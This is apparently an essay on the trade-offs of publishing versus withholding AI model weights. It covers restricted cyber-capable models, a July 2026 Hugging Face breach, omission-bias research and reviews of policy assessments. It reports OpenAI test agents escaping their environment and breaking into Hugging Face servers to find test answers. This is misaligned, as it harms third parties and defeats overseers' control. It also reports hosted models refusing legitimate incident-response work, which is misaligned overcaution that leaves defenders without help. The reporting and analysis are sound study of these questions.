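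Such a law could reduce dependence without the release of any weights. It could require officials to give their reasons to an independent reviewer within days, and require providers to keep an older model running while they withdraw a newer one. For commercial cut-offs, where there is no emergency, it could set a minimum notice period of several months. Customers would still have to trust the government to follow its own law, which would be harder for a hospital in Brazil than for one in Ohio.

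## Cyber defence when the strongest models are restricted: two cases from 2026

A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them or help a criminal break in. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to favour the owners by giving its strongest model only to selected organisations. Three months later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and hosted models would not help the company investigate.

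### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to fix important software first. It therefore withheld ordinary hosted access as well as the weights.

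Project Glasswing let chosen organisations use the model. Anthropic named eleven partners at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use. Willison, an independent developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

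In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

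Organisations that were not launch partners had to wait or ask for access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for the model, and that OpenAI was vetting defenders in a similar way. Choosing who gets access gives AI companies influence over other markets. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products, were among the launch partners, so a competitor without access had reason to worry about losing customers. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run the work.

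About 200 organisations is a tiny share of those at risk. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The partners' repairs reach far beyond the partners themselves. For example, a hospital that runs Windows receives Microsoft's fixes. But those fixes don't cover the hospital's own booking system, or a server its staff have set up badly.

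### Flaws found and flaws repaired

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the first weeks, reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

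Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects that much of the internet depends on, and published figures for each stage of the work.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that security firms or Anthropic had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that proved to be real | 1,587 |
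| Checked flaws that proved to be high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had repaired | 75 |

(The 530 reported flaws include some that Anthropic passed on unchecked, at the maintainers' request.)

Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws waiting to be reported. Maintainers had repaired fewer than 6% of the 1,357 serious flaws that it had reported or was ready to report. Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust it without providing details.

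Anthropic had partial answers to both complaints. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Publishing the details of an unfixed flaw would also help attackers. For many flaws, Anthropic instead published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Outsiders can later use the hash to check that Anthropic has not changed its account, but they can't use it now to judge whether the flaw is serious.

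Anthropic also conceded that the low number of repairs reflected a real problem. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The model had made flaws easy to find, but people still had to check each one and write, test and distribute a repair.

Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic sold more widely, may have led to more repairs in the same period. Business customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That total may include many minor flaws, so it is not directly comparable with the 75. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to the fact that these customers were fixing their own code. Restricting the strongest model to a few partners makes most sense if those partners can repair what they find.

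### How long the head start lasted

In June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. At least one company probably had models with broadly similar abilities sooner. In July, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face found and used previously unknown flaws in real systems.

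An open model took slightly longer. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, came close to Mythos Preview on the Chrome test. Partners who joined Glasswing in April therefore had roughly four months before criminals could download a model that was comparable for at least some tasks. The healthcare and water companies that joined in June had about two months, and some defenders lost two weeks of that when the US government suspended Mythos 5, the successor model.

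Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 gave its security partners a head start too, but Z.ai published the weights only about two weeks after announcing the model. In Anthropic's figures, serious flaws took that long to patch on average, which leaves users no time to install the patch.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with their refusals deliberately reduced, and the agents escaped the test environment to look for the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected to the test.

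Hugging Face published the fullest account of the defence, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. A monitoring system that uses language models to sort security warnings had spotted the break-in. Responders then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions.

They first gave the log to leading hosted models. The analysis required them to submit real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, had told Axios when the company released Fable 5 in June that the safeguards were deliberately conservative and might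 divert legitimate security work.

The responders switched to the open model GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers, so the attack data, including passwords and other credentials, never left the company. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this advice because it has built its business on open models. But its account is specific, and it said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

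GLM-5.2 sped up the investigation, but the monitoring system had already detected the attack. Without GLM-5.2, the responders could have tried an older open model or done more of the work by hand. The delay might have mattered a lot if the agents had still been active or had been trying to cause damage. Nobody has estimated how much harm the faster analysis prevented.

The responders used GLM-5.2, which was months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks but good enough to read the log. Like the suspension of Fable 5, the case is a stronger argument for keeping capable open models available than for publishing the weights of the strongest ones.

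Running a model in-house may be too expensive for a small organisation. Commenters on Hugging Face's disclosure raised this problem, and one replied that four of Nvidia's Spark desktop machines could run GLM-5.2. A clinic, for example, could instead rent the model from a hosting company. This might avoid the refusals, but it would send the clinic's credentials to another company.

### What withholding the weights could not prevent

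The attacking agents ran on closed OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had escaped from inside OpenAI. Hugging Face had first supposed, wrongly, that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open model without any. Keeping the weights private could not contain a danger that arose during the developer's own tests, but better isolation and monitoring might have.

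Publishing the weights would not have prevented the attack either, and it would have made the aftermath worse. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it, none of which it could have done with published copies.

The attack would probably have happened whether model weights were released or withheld, so it does not support either choice. The refusals that Hugging Face met are a drawback of hosted access, but a provider can reduce them without releasing any weights.

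### Trusted access

A trusted-access programme gives approved users a hosted model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the attack. Anthropic already had one, but it covers only the Opus and Sonnet models, according to the company's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, which describes an earlier version. Approval might therefore have helped Hugging Face with Opus but not with Fable. Hugging Face did not say in its disclosure whether it had applied.

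Anthropic expanded the programme on 6 October. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which now include Mythos models. The lowest, Defense Access, covers the work Hugging Face needed, including incident response and analysis of malicious software. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, with a government identity document and possibly a live photograph. Penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, need a higher tier. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government.

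Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four and a half days, so a company that applied on discovering a similar break-in might wait through much of it. Defenders who want this kind of help need to get approval before an attack, just as they would need to set up an open model beforehand. Approved users may still have some requests refused, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access if it sees them break its policies.

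Defenders who use trusted access also have to send their data to the model's developer. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, although it makes some exceptions. In the July attack, a victim using OpenAI's programme would have been sending evidence to OpenAI before either of them knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

Another approach gives defenders the model's results without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask it to write an attack. This suits routine checks but would restrict an investigator who needs to ask unexpected questions.

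| Option | Help with analysing an attack | Where the data goes | Obstacles for a criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted model | Safeguards may block it | To the provider | Refusals, filters and monitoring |
| Hosted model with trusted access | Broad, once the provider approves the user | To the provider, which usually keeps it | Identity checks and monitoring |
| Tool that returns only results | Limited to the tool's set task | To the provider or the tool's maker | No direct control of the model |
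| Open model run in-house | Broad, if the model is good enough | Nowhere | The cost of hardware |

### Whether wide access favours defence

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that attackers already use unrestricted agents, so defenders need the same abilities. He calls open models the fastest way to give everyone those abilities (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, concludes more broadly that American developers have no reason to stop their models from doing tasks that Chinese models perform freely.

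The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik made a more careful version of the argument, saying that restricting legitimate defenders creates an "asymmetric disadvantage" while capable models remain available to attackers, CNA reported. In July, attackers did have a model capable of analysing a log, since anyone could download GLM-5.2. For the hardest work that Mythos Preview could do in April, they probably had no such model, because there was no comparable one available to them that anyone knew of. Olejnik's argument is therefore compatible with Project Glasswing in its first months, at least for the defenders who were admitted, but it becomes a stronger objection to restrictions as open models catch up.

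Dario Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks it at least as likely to help attackers more. His main example, in a statement Anthropic published in July, was biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants developers to test powerful models, open and closed, before release instead of assuming which side they would help more.

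His example doesn't apply directly to software, where a repair can take days and copying it costs almost nothing. But the Glasswing figures give his doubt some support. Suppose attackers and defenders get the same model on the same day and immediately find the same flaw. The patch takes two weeks, the average for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. If users then take 30 days to install it (an invented figure), attackers have 44 days to exploit the flaw. If defenders get the model at least 44 days before attackers do, users will have installed the patch by the time attackers find the flaw.

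A head start helps an overloaded project less. Volunteers who have 40 flaws to repair and time for one a week would still have 23 left after 17 weeks, or about four months. More people or money for repairs would help them more than a longer delay. Anthropic's August announcement included $35 million in credits for open-source security, which can pay for AI help with patches but not for a maintainer's time.

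Wide access may favour defenders in the long run, even if it favours attackers at first. Repairing a flaw removes it for everyone who installs the repair, and developers can use the same models to catch new flaws before they publish their software. Anthropic hopes defenders will have a permanent advantage once the dangerous transition is over. How long that transition lasts will probably depend more on hospitals and other organisations that are slow to install repairs than on Microsoft or Google.

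The balance also depends on the task. Reconstructing a past attack mainly helps the victim, while writing a new exploit helps anyone who wants to break in. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told CNA that American developers should redesign access instead of abandoning safeguards. Anthropic's tiers, for example, let a defender study malicious software without also letting them develop exploits. A developer can't attach such a condition to published weights. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it would process attack material, but attackers can use it for that too.

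## Omission bias: why the harms of withholding may go uncounted

Hugging Face knew which hosted models had refused to help it and could tell the public. Other organisations harmed by a developer's decision to withhold weights may know much less. If criminals steal a company's data through an undiscovered flaw, the company can't tell whether an open model would have helped it find the flaw in time. Some harms of withholding may therefore go unnoticed and uncounted. People may underrate the harms they do notice because of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from an act as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting.

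### The vaccination experiments

Much of the research on omission bias uses hypothetical vaccines. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, told 53 students about a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent every case, but its side effects would kill some children. The students gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they thought a government should still make vaccination compulsory.

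Compulsory vaccination would save lives as long as the vaccine killed fewer than 10 in 10,000. But 23% of the students would accept no deaths from the vaccine, 57% set a limit between 1 and 8 in 10,000, and only 9% accepted 9 or more. A fivefold increase in the vaccine's price hardly changed the answers, so cost doesn't explain their caution.

The students also considered a version in which the vaccine killed only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. The share who accepted 9 deaths in 10,000 rose to 47%, although the total number of deaths did not change. Many students seem to have objected to killing a child who would otherwise have lived, rather than to the number of deaths.

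In another experiment, 40 people said how deadly a flu would have to be before they would vaccinate their own child. For a vaccine that would kill 10 in 100,000 children, the average answer was 2,584 flu deaths per 100,000, more than 250 times as many. A few extreme answers can raise an average, so a typical participant may have accepted the vaccine at a lower flu death rate.

Missing information made people more reluctant to act. Ritov and Baron told participants that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine, but that no available test could identify them. The overall risk stayed the same, yet the average vaccine death rate they would accept for their own child fell from about 5.5 to 4.4 in 10,000. Learning of a similar group vulnerable to the flu had no significant effect.

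*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) also studied moral judgements. In one story, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. The player either recommends the dressing or says nothing while his opponent orders it. Of 57 students, 65% judged saying nothing less bad than recommending the dressing, and one student judged it worse.

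To test whether people judge acts more harshly only because they assume that someone who acts has worse intentions, Spranca and colleagues wrote a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when his opponent orders it unprompted. Of the 33 students who thought John's intentions were the same either way, 10 still judged recommending the dressing to be worse than staying silent, and none judged staying silent to be worse.

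The bias appeared less often when people compared medical options. Forty-eight participants rated two options for an infection: a treatment with a 15% chance of causing brain damage, or no treatment and a 20% chance of brain damage. In 13% of comparisons, they rated no treatment higher despite its greater risk. When Spranca and colleagues swapped the risks, participants rated the riskier treatment higher in only 2% of comparisons.

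### How strong the bias is

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, doubted that a general omission bias had much to do with vaccination. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced, and a clear majority of each group said yes. Further experiments suggested that earlier measures could make most people look opposed to vaccination when they weren't. Participants tended to choose whatever they expected to regret least, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse.

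In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov (2004) replied with new data and found the bias again. They reported that some people have the opposite bias, towards acting, but argued that omission bias is a concern even if only a substantial minority show it. They also concluded that the bias depends largely on whether someone causes harm directly or indirectly, rather than on whether they act. Publishing weights harms people only indirectly, through criminals who misuse the weights, so the bias against release may be weaker than the bias against vaccination.

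In *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) combined the results of 21 samples from earlier research. They estimated that people judge harmful acts more harshly than equivalent omissions by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person judging the act is harsher than about 67% of people judging the omission. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true effect could be small or fairly large. The researchers also found some signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

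Omission bias was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. It may therefore affect how the public judges a developer more than it affects the developer's own choice, unless the developer worries about the public's judgement.

People may also choose differently on behalf of others. Researchers in Ann Arbor asked 2,400 people to act as a patient, parent, doctor or medical director and choose between a 10% risk of death from flu and a 5% risk of death from a vaccine. Scientific American reported that those deciding for others chose the vaccine more often than those deciding for themselves. An earlier, much smaller study by Spranca and colleagues found no significant difference between such roles. Developers mostly impose the risks of release on other people, so the larger study is another reason to expect their omission bias to be weaker than experiments on personal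 choices suggest.

### Blame and attributability

A manager who weighed acts and omissions equally might still prefer to withhold weights because of attributability, which is how easily people can trace a harm to one identifiable decision-maker. People can more easily blame a developer for releasing weights than for withholding them.

Attributability and omission bias are separate. Participants in the vaccine experiments knew all the relevant death rates, so they can't have answered as they did because they failed to notice the harm. Spranca and colleagues also tested whether the chance of being seen affected moral judgements. Only 4 of 27 participants thought it was worse to take a stranger's change in plain view than to take it unseen.

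The chance of blame affects the incentives of companies and officials. Ritov and Baron describe two polio vaccines. The Sabin vaccine was safer overall, but it occasionally caused polio, and its maker was liable for those cases. Nobody had sued the maker of the Salk vaccine, which sometimes failed to prevent polio. A family could blame a company for an infection that its vaccine caused, but would probably blame the virus for one that a vaccine failed to stop.

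One argument against "seeding" hurricanes, which means scattering particles into the clouds to weaken a storm, is that it might reduce the total damage but move some of it to different people. On this argument, officials would be responsible to those people in a way that they were not for the original storm.

Officials who approve drugs face a similar problem. If they approve a dangerous drug, the injured patients can name the drug and the agency that approved it. If they delay a useful one, some patients die of their disease, and their families usually can't know that the drug would have saved them. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to delay, even when delay leads to more deaths than approval would.

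*The Omission Strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011) tested whether people choose omissions to avoid punishment. In an online game, one player could take either 10 or 90 cents of another player's dollar. If the first player let a 15-second timer run out, they got 85 cents and the other player got nothing. This was worse for both players than taking 90 cents, but 28% of first players did it anyway. When a third person could fine the player who took the money, the share rose to 51%. A second experiment, which also allowed an even split, found a similar rise from 21% to 49%.

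In the first experiment, third parties punished players less for letting the timer run out than for taking 90 cents, with average fines of about 14 and 21 cents. But the players who lost money judged the two choices about equally wrong. Omissions may therefore protect a decision-maker mainly from blame by bystanders, such as voters and journalists, and by victims who don't know what happened.

These participants played online for less than a dollar, so the experiment is evidence that the motive exists but doesn't show how strong it is in a ministry or an AI company. *When taking action means accepting responsibility* offers some evidence from people with more at stake, linking omission bias in parents to the blame they expect to bear for a vaccine's side effects.

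Blame for omissions is also harder to assign. Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, give the example of litter that one person dropped on a beach but everyone nearby could have picked up. Punishing the person who dropped it takes the least effort. They also ran games with 580 participants in which harm occurred only if some players acted and others failed to repair the damage. Participants preferred to punish those who acted, even when two players had acted and only one had failed to help, but many punished both kinds of player.

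The harm from withholding weights can be hard to blame on anyone in particular, because many parties could have prevented it. If a clinic has no suitable open model, it could blame every developer that kept one private and every government that could have paid for one, but with so many candidates it will probably blame none of them.

### Applying this to a release decision

A company that has just trained a model must decide whether to publish its weights. Because the weights are already on its own servers, publishing seems like an action, while withholding seems to leave things as they are. Managers with omission bias will therefore take harm from misuse of the published model more seriously than an equal amount of harm from withholding.

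The managers next consider who will download the model, knowing that some will be criminals but not which ones. Ritov and Baron's results suggest that this missing information will make the managers more reluctant to publish. Similar unknowns about withholding, such as which hospitals would have used the model, may hardly affect them. Nobody in the vaccine experiments could obtain the missing information, but a developer can sometimes learn more by waiting, so part of its reluctance may be reasonable.

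The managers may also think about how the public will react. If criminals use the published model to attack a bank, the public can blame the company once investigators identify the model. If the company withholds the weights and a bank falls to an attack that its defenders would have stopped with the model, the bank will blame the attacker or its own staff. This gives the managers a reason to withhold even if they consider both attacks equally bad.

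None of the experiments described here tested decisions about AI release, so applying their results to those decisions is an inference from studies involving vaccines, salad dressing and small sums of money. Researchers could test it directly by giving all participants the same estimates of harm from publishing and withholding. They would tell half the participants that the weights stay private unless the company publishes them, and the other half that the weights become public on a fixed date unless the company intervenes. If omission bias affects these decisions, support for publication would be lower in the first group, where publishing requires an act. Researchers could also vary whether anyone will trace the harm, to measure the effect of attributability separately.

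A company's decision to withhold weights isn't evidence of bias on its own, since the company may simply want to sell hosted access.

The harms of withholding also differ in how easily people can trace them.

| Harm | Would the victim know what caused it? | Whom could the victim blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals attack with a published model | Only if investigators identify the model | The attackers, and the developer that published it |
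| A hosted provider cuts off a customer | Yes | The provider, or a government that ordered it |
| A shared hosted model fails | Usually | The provider |
| An attack succeeds because a defender had no good model | Rarely | Any developer that could have supplied one |
| Outsiders miss a fault that they would have found with the weights | Not before the fault does harm, and perhaps not then | The developer, if someone finds the fault |
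| A few companies gradually gain power | Rarely | No single decision-maker |

The suspension of Fable 5 was hard to overlook because it had a date, a named company and a named official. Any undercount of withholding's harms is probably larger for undefended firms, missed faults and concentrated power than for sudden losses of access like this one.

### Whether the asymmetry is a mistake

The word "bias" implies that people are wrong to treat acts and omissions differently when the consequences are the same. Ritov and Baron defend this view with the example of a choice between killing 5 people and letting 10 die, with the victims drawn at random from the same population. Each member is half as likely to die if the decision-maker kills the 5, so each would prefer that choice.

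Many philosophers reject this reasoning and hold that a person's right not to be killed is stronger than another person's claim to be rescued. Most people would agree that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others who need organs. Spranca and colleagues reply that such arguments depend on intuitions about particular cases, and that philosophers' intuitions can be biased too. But the view that only consequences matter also needs support, and many people find it less convincing than the patient's right to live.

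Ritov and Baron's argument also fits model weights poorly, because the people harmed by release and the people harmed by withholding aren't drawn at random from one population. A pensioner who is an easy target for fraud may gain nothing from a hospital's private copy of a model, and could reasonably oppose publication even if it reduced total harm.

Even if doing harm is worse than allowing it, withholding isn't necessarily the better choice. A developer that publishes weights gives criminals a tool, which is usually less serious than committing fraud or another crime itself. Withholding can also involve harmful acts, such as closing a hospital's account.

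The moral objection to release is weaker when marginal risk is low, as when criminals would have harmed the same people with an older model. Similarly, people in Ritov and Baron's experiment were much more willing to accept a vaccine if the only children it killed would have died of the disease anyway.

### Hidden harms on the other side

Withholding weights may protect developers from blame less than the example of the bank suggests, because misuse of open models can also be hard to trace. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter defending open weights acknowledged that modified versions are hard to track, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada açık kaynak savaşı. Dev teknoloji şirketlerinden ortak bildiri* (2026). A developer can escape blame for a release when nobody can tell which model the criminals used.

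Undercounting the harms of both publishing and withholding could favour either choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model causes 60 units of harm and withholding it causes 80. If people trace half of the harm from publishing but only a fifth of the harm from withholding, they count 30 units from publishing and 16 from withholding, and wrongly prefer to withhold. Now suppose that withholding causes only 50 units, of which people still trace a fifth, and that criminals hide so well that people trace only a tenth of the harm from publishing. They then count 6 units from publishing and 10 from withholding, and wrongly prefer to publish. These shares are very hard to estimate because doing so requires knowing how much harm nobody has traced.

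Wealthy companies also call attention to the harms of withholding. Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, reports that the July letter had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. They could also point to a named victim, Hugging Face. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) covered the letter together with Hugging Face's complaint about closed models.

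Influential companies can draw attention to a neglected harm of withholding weights, but they can also exaggerate it. They have the strongest reason to publicise harms to their own business, such as dependence on a competitor's model, and less reason to look for a small clinic that never found out what an open model could have done for it. Their advocacy may therefore correct the undercount of only some harms.

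### Describing both options as acts

An assessor can check for omission bias by describing publishing and withholding as acts, while keeping the estimates of harm the same. For example, with invented numbers:

- The company gives everyone a permanent copy of the model. It expects criminals to use the copies in 40 additional successful attacks a year.
- The company keeps every copy for itself and turns away defenders who ask for one. It expects 50 additional successful attacks a year on those defenders, even with the help they can get from hosted models.

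An assessor who rejects publishing because of the 40 attacks, but accepts the 50 attacks under withholding, needs a reason for the difference. A good reason might be that publishing is permanent, that its worst outcomes may be more severe, or that the attacks may fall on people who gain nothing from open models.

An assessor who instead believes that helping attackers is worse than failing to help defenders can state how much worse. If an attack the company helped cause counts 1.5 times as much as one it failed to prevent, publishing scores 60 for harm and withholding 50, so withholding is better. At 1.25 times, the two are equal. Colleagues can then argue about the number, which they couldn't do if it were only implied by the choice of words.

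Descriptions of releasing and withholding weights have to be fair. Calling release "arming criminals" or withholding "abandoning hospitals" would add new distortions. Even small differences in wording can matter. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with almost 50,000 participants, found that moral judgements differed by 0.50 standard deviations between positive and negative descriptions of the same thing, or 0.22 after correction for publication bias. The experiments did not compare acts with omissions, so redescribing a release decision could have a larger or smaller effect.

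If the effect size were 0.22, a company would need about 325 people to read each version for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A panel of ten assessors is too small for such a test, but each member can judge both the original description and the redescription, then explain any change. Assessors whose judgement changes should re-examine their reasons and keep only those that still apply when both options are described as acts, because the change alone doesn't show which judgement was right.

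## How published assessments count the risks of withholding

Most published assessments of open weights list what people would lose if developers kept their models private, but the main ones don't estimate how large those losses would be. They also set different standards of proof, so careful readers can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Ryan Greenblatt has gone further, comparing the deaths that release might cause with those it might prevent.

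Two of the four assessments date from 2024. Kapoor and colleagues published theirs in February, and the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July. President Biden had requested the NTIA report in an executive order. The other two are *Beyond the Binary*, from a Brussels think tank and dated July 2025, and the 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues, which a developer of open models helped write. The International AI Safety Report also discusses open weights, as part of a much wider review.

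### The losses that each assessment lists

The assessments mostly describe these losses as benefits of release. Each row of the table is a risk of withholding, and the entries give the closest match in each assessment.

| Risk of withholding | Kapoor and colleagues | NTIA | *Beyond the Binary* | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | Developers alone decide what a model may do | A few developers control the market | Not listed | A few countries and companies control AI |
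| Dependence on providers | Researchers lose models that providers retire | Providers may cut off start-ups that compete with them | Only in passing, as a French concern about sovereignty | Defenders rely on a few closed providers |
| Monoculture | Open models may reduce it | Open models may reduce it, or create a new one | Not listed | Shared flaws appear as a risk of *release* |
| Weaker scrutiny | Listed | Listed | Only as a reason some developers give for releasing | Listed |

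The assessments disagree most about monoculture. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to reduce it, because users can customise them. Tse and colleagues worry that many products will be built on a few open base models, and that the products' owners won't install corrected versions. Both effects are plausible, and no study has measured which is larger.

NTIA was considering government restrictions, so it also lists losses that one developer's decision would not cause. For example, investment and skilled workers might move to countries with looser rules.

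The previous edition of the International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, devoted a chapter to the risks of open-weight models, as *Beyond the Binary* notes. It also treated market concentration and single points of failure as a systemic risk, meaning a risk to society as a whole. IISD's summary of the latest edition, from February 2026, is titled *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. It lists two systemic risks, to jobs and to human autonomy, neither of which has much to do with withholding weights.

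The 2026 edition credits open models with benefits such as privacy and easier adaptation to minority languages. According to Tse and colleagues, it says these benefits may outweigh the added risk. IISD reports that the edition also finds that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when weights are open.

### Numbers for the wrong things

None of these assessments estimates how much harm withholding causes. NTIA's figures on competition show unequal access to computing power, which publishing weights would not change. Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while a proposed national AI research resource would have received $2.6 billion over six years. NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to have much effect on the market for the most advanced models.

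Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at 2024 prices (3.3 million hours of chip time at $1.80 an hour). Publishing the weights saved that expense only for users who would otherwise have trained their own model. Most would have paid for a hosted model instead. If Meta had withheld the weights, they would have lost the difference between hosting fees and the cost of running Llama 2, plus whatever value they placed on control.

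*Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that few studies cover the economic benefits of open-weight models, and uses evidence from related fields instead. It cites a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy, and a projection from another study that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. These figures are weak proxies for the benefits of open weights, partly because open-source software includes programs that run on almost any computer, whereas a large model needs expensive chips. They also measure the value of openness as a whole, while a decision about releasing weights depends on how much value an open model adds over a hosted one.

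The assessments have few numbers for misuse either, so the lack of numbers for withholding doesn't by itself favour one side. But without them, none of the assessments can support a claim about which risk is larger. NTIA admits this, saying that models are changing too fast for anyone to conclude whether open ones bring more marginal risks than benefits.

### What they compare release with

A fair comparison measures risks and benefits against the same alternative future. NTIA's definition of marginal risk and benefit meets this requirement well. Under this definition, an effect counts only if it is greater with open weights than with closed weights, with smaller models or other technology such as search engines, and with models already published.

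NTIA would count a new open model's risks and benefits only where they exceed those of models already available. For example, if last year's open model writes scam emails and summarises a hospital's records as well as the new one does, NTIA would count neither the scams written with the new model nor its privacy benefits.

NTIA is less even-handed when it discusses restrictions. It points out that if other countries keep publishing models, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. By the same reasoning, many of the benefits would persist too, since researchers could study the foreign models. But NTIA lists lost transparency and slower safety research as costs of an American restriction without discounting them to account for those models. Foreign releases would not reduce some of the other costs it lists, such as weaker American influence abroad.

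NTIA's mandate also covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model that people have used to make child sexual abuse images, has 860 million parameters. Restricting only large models would therefore have downsides without preventing one of the clearest harms that open models already cause.

*Beyond the Binary* notes that one company can withhold a model while another publishes a similar one, and gives this as a reason for common standards. If every developer followed the same standard, withholding a model would prevent more misuse but also more beneficial use, because neither criminals nor hospitals could turn to another open model. The paper says some models might eventually be too dangerous for any form of open release, and that withholding them may be the safest course. This would leave most of the world without those models,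 but the paper doesn't estimate the benefits that would be lost.

Both *Beyond the Binary* and Tse and colleagues consider options between publishing the weights and keeping them entirely private. A developer could let approved researchers download a model, much as the medical database UK Biobank shares records with approved scientists. This would allow some outside scrutiny with less risk than full release. It would do little for a small clinic that wants a model nobody can withdraw, unless the clinic was also approved for a copy.

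### Who has to prove what

Kapoor and colleagues set a demanding six-step framework for claims about misuse and checked seven earlier studies against it. Six were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues stress that this doesn't make those studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models increase the risk.

They did not apply the six steps to the benefits of release. They based their case for the benefits on the properties of open models, added caveats, and called for research to test the benefits. But an assessor could use the steps for both risks and benefits. The table compares their 2024 analysis of one kind of misuse with an illustration of how the steps could apply to a hospital that relies on a hosted model.

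| Step | Misuse: criminals search for software flaws | Withholding: a hospital loses its hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws | The provider or a government ends access |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Hospitals already depend on other software suppliers |
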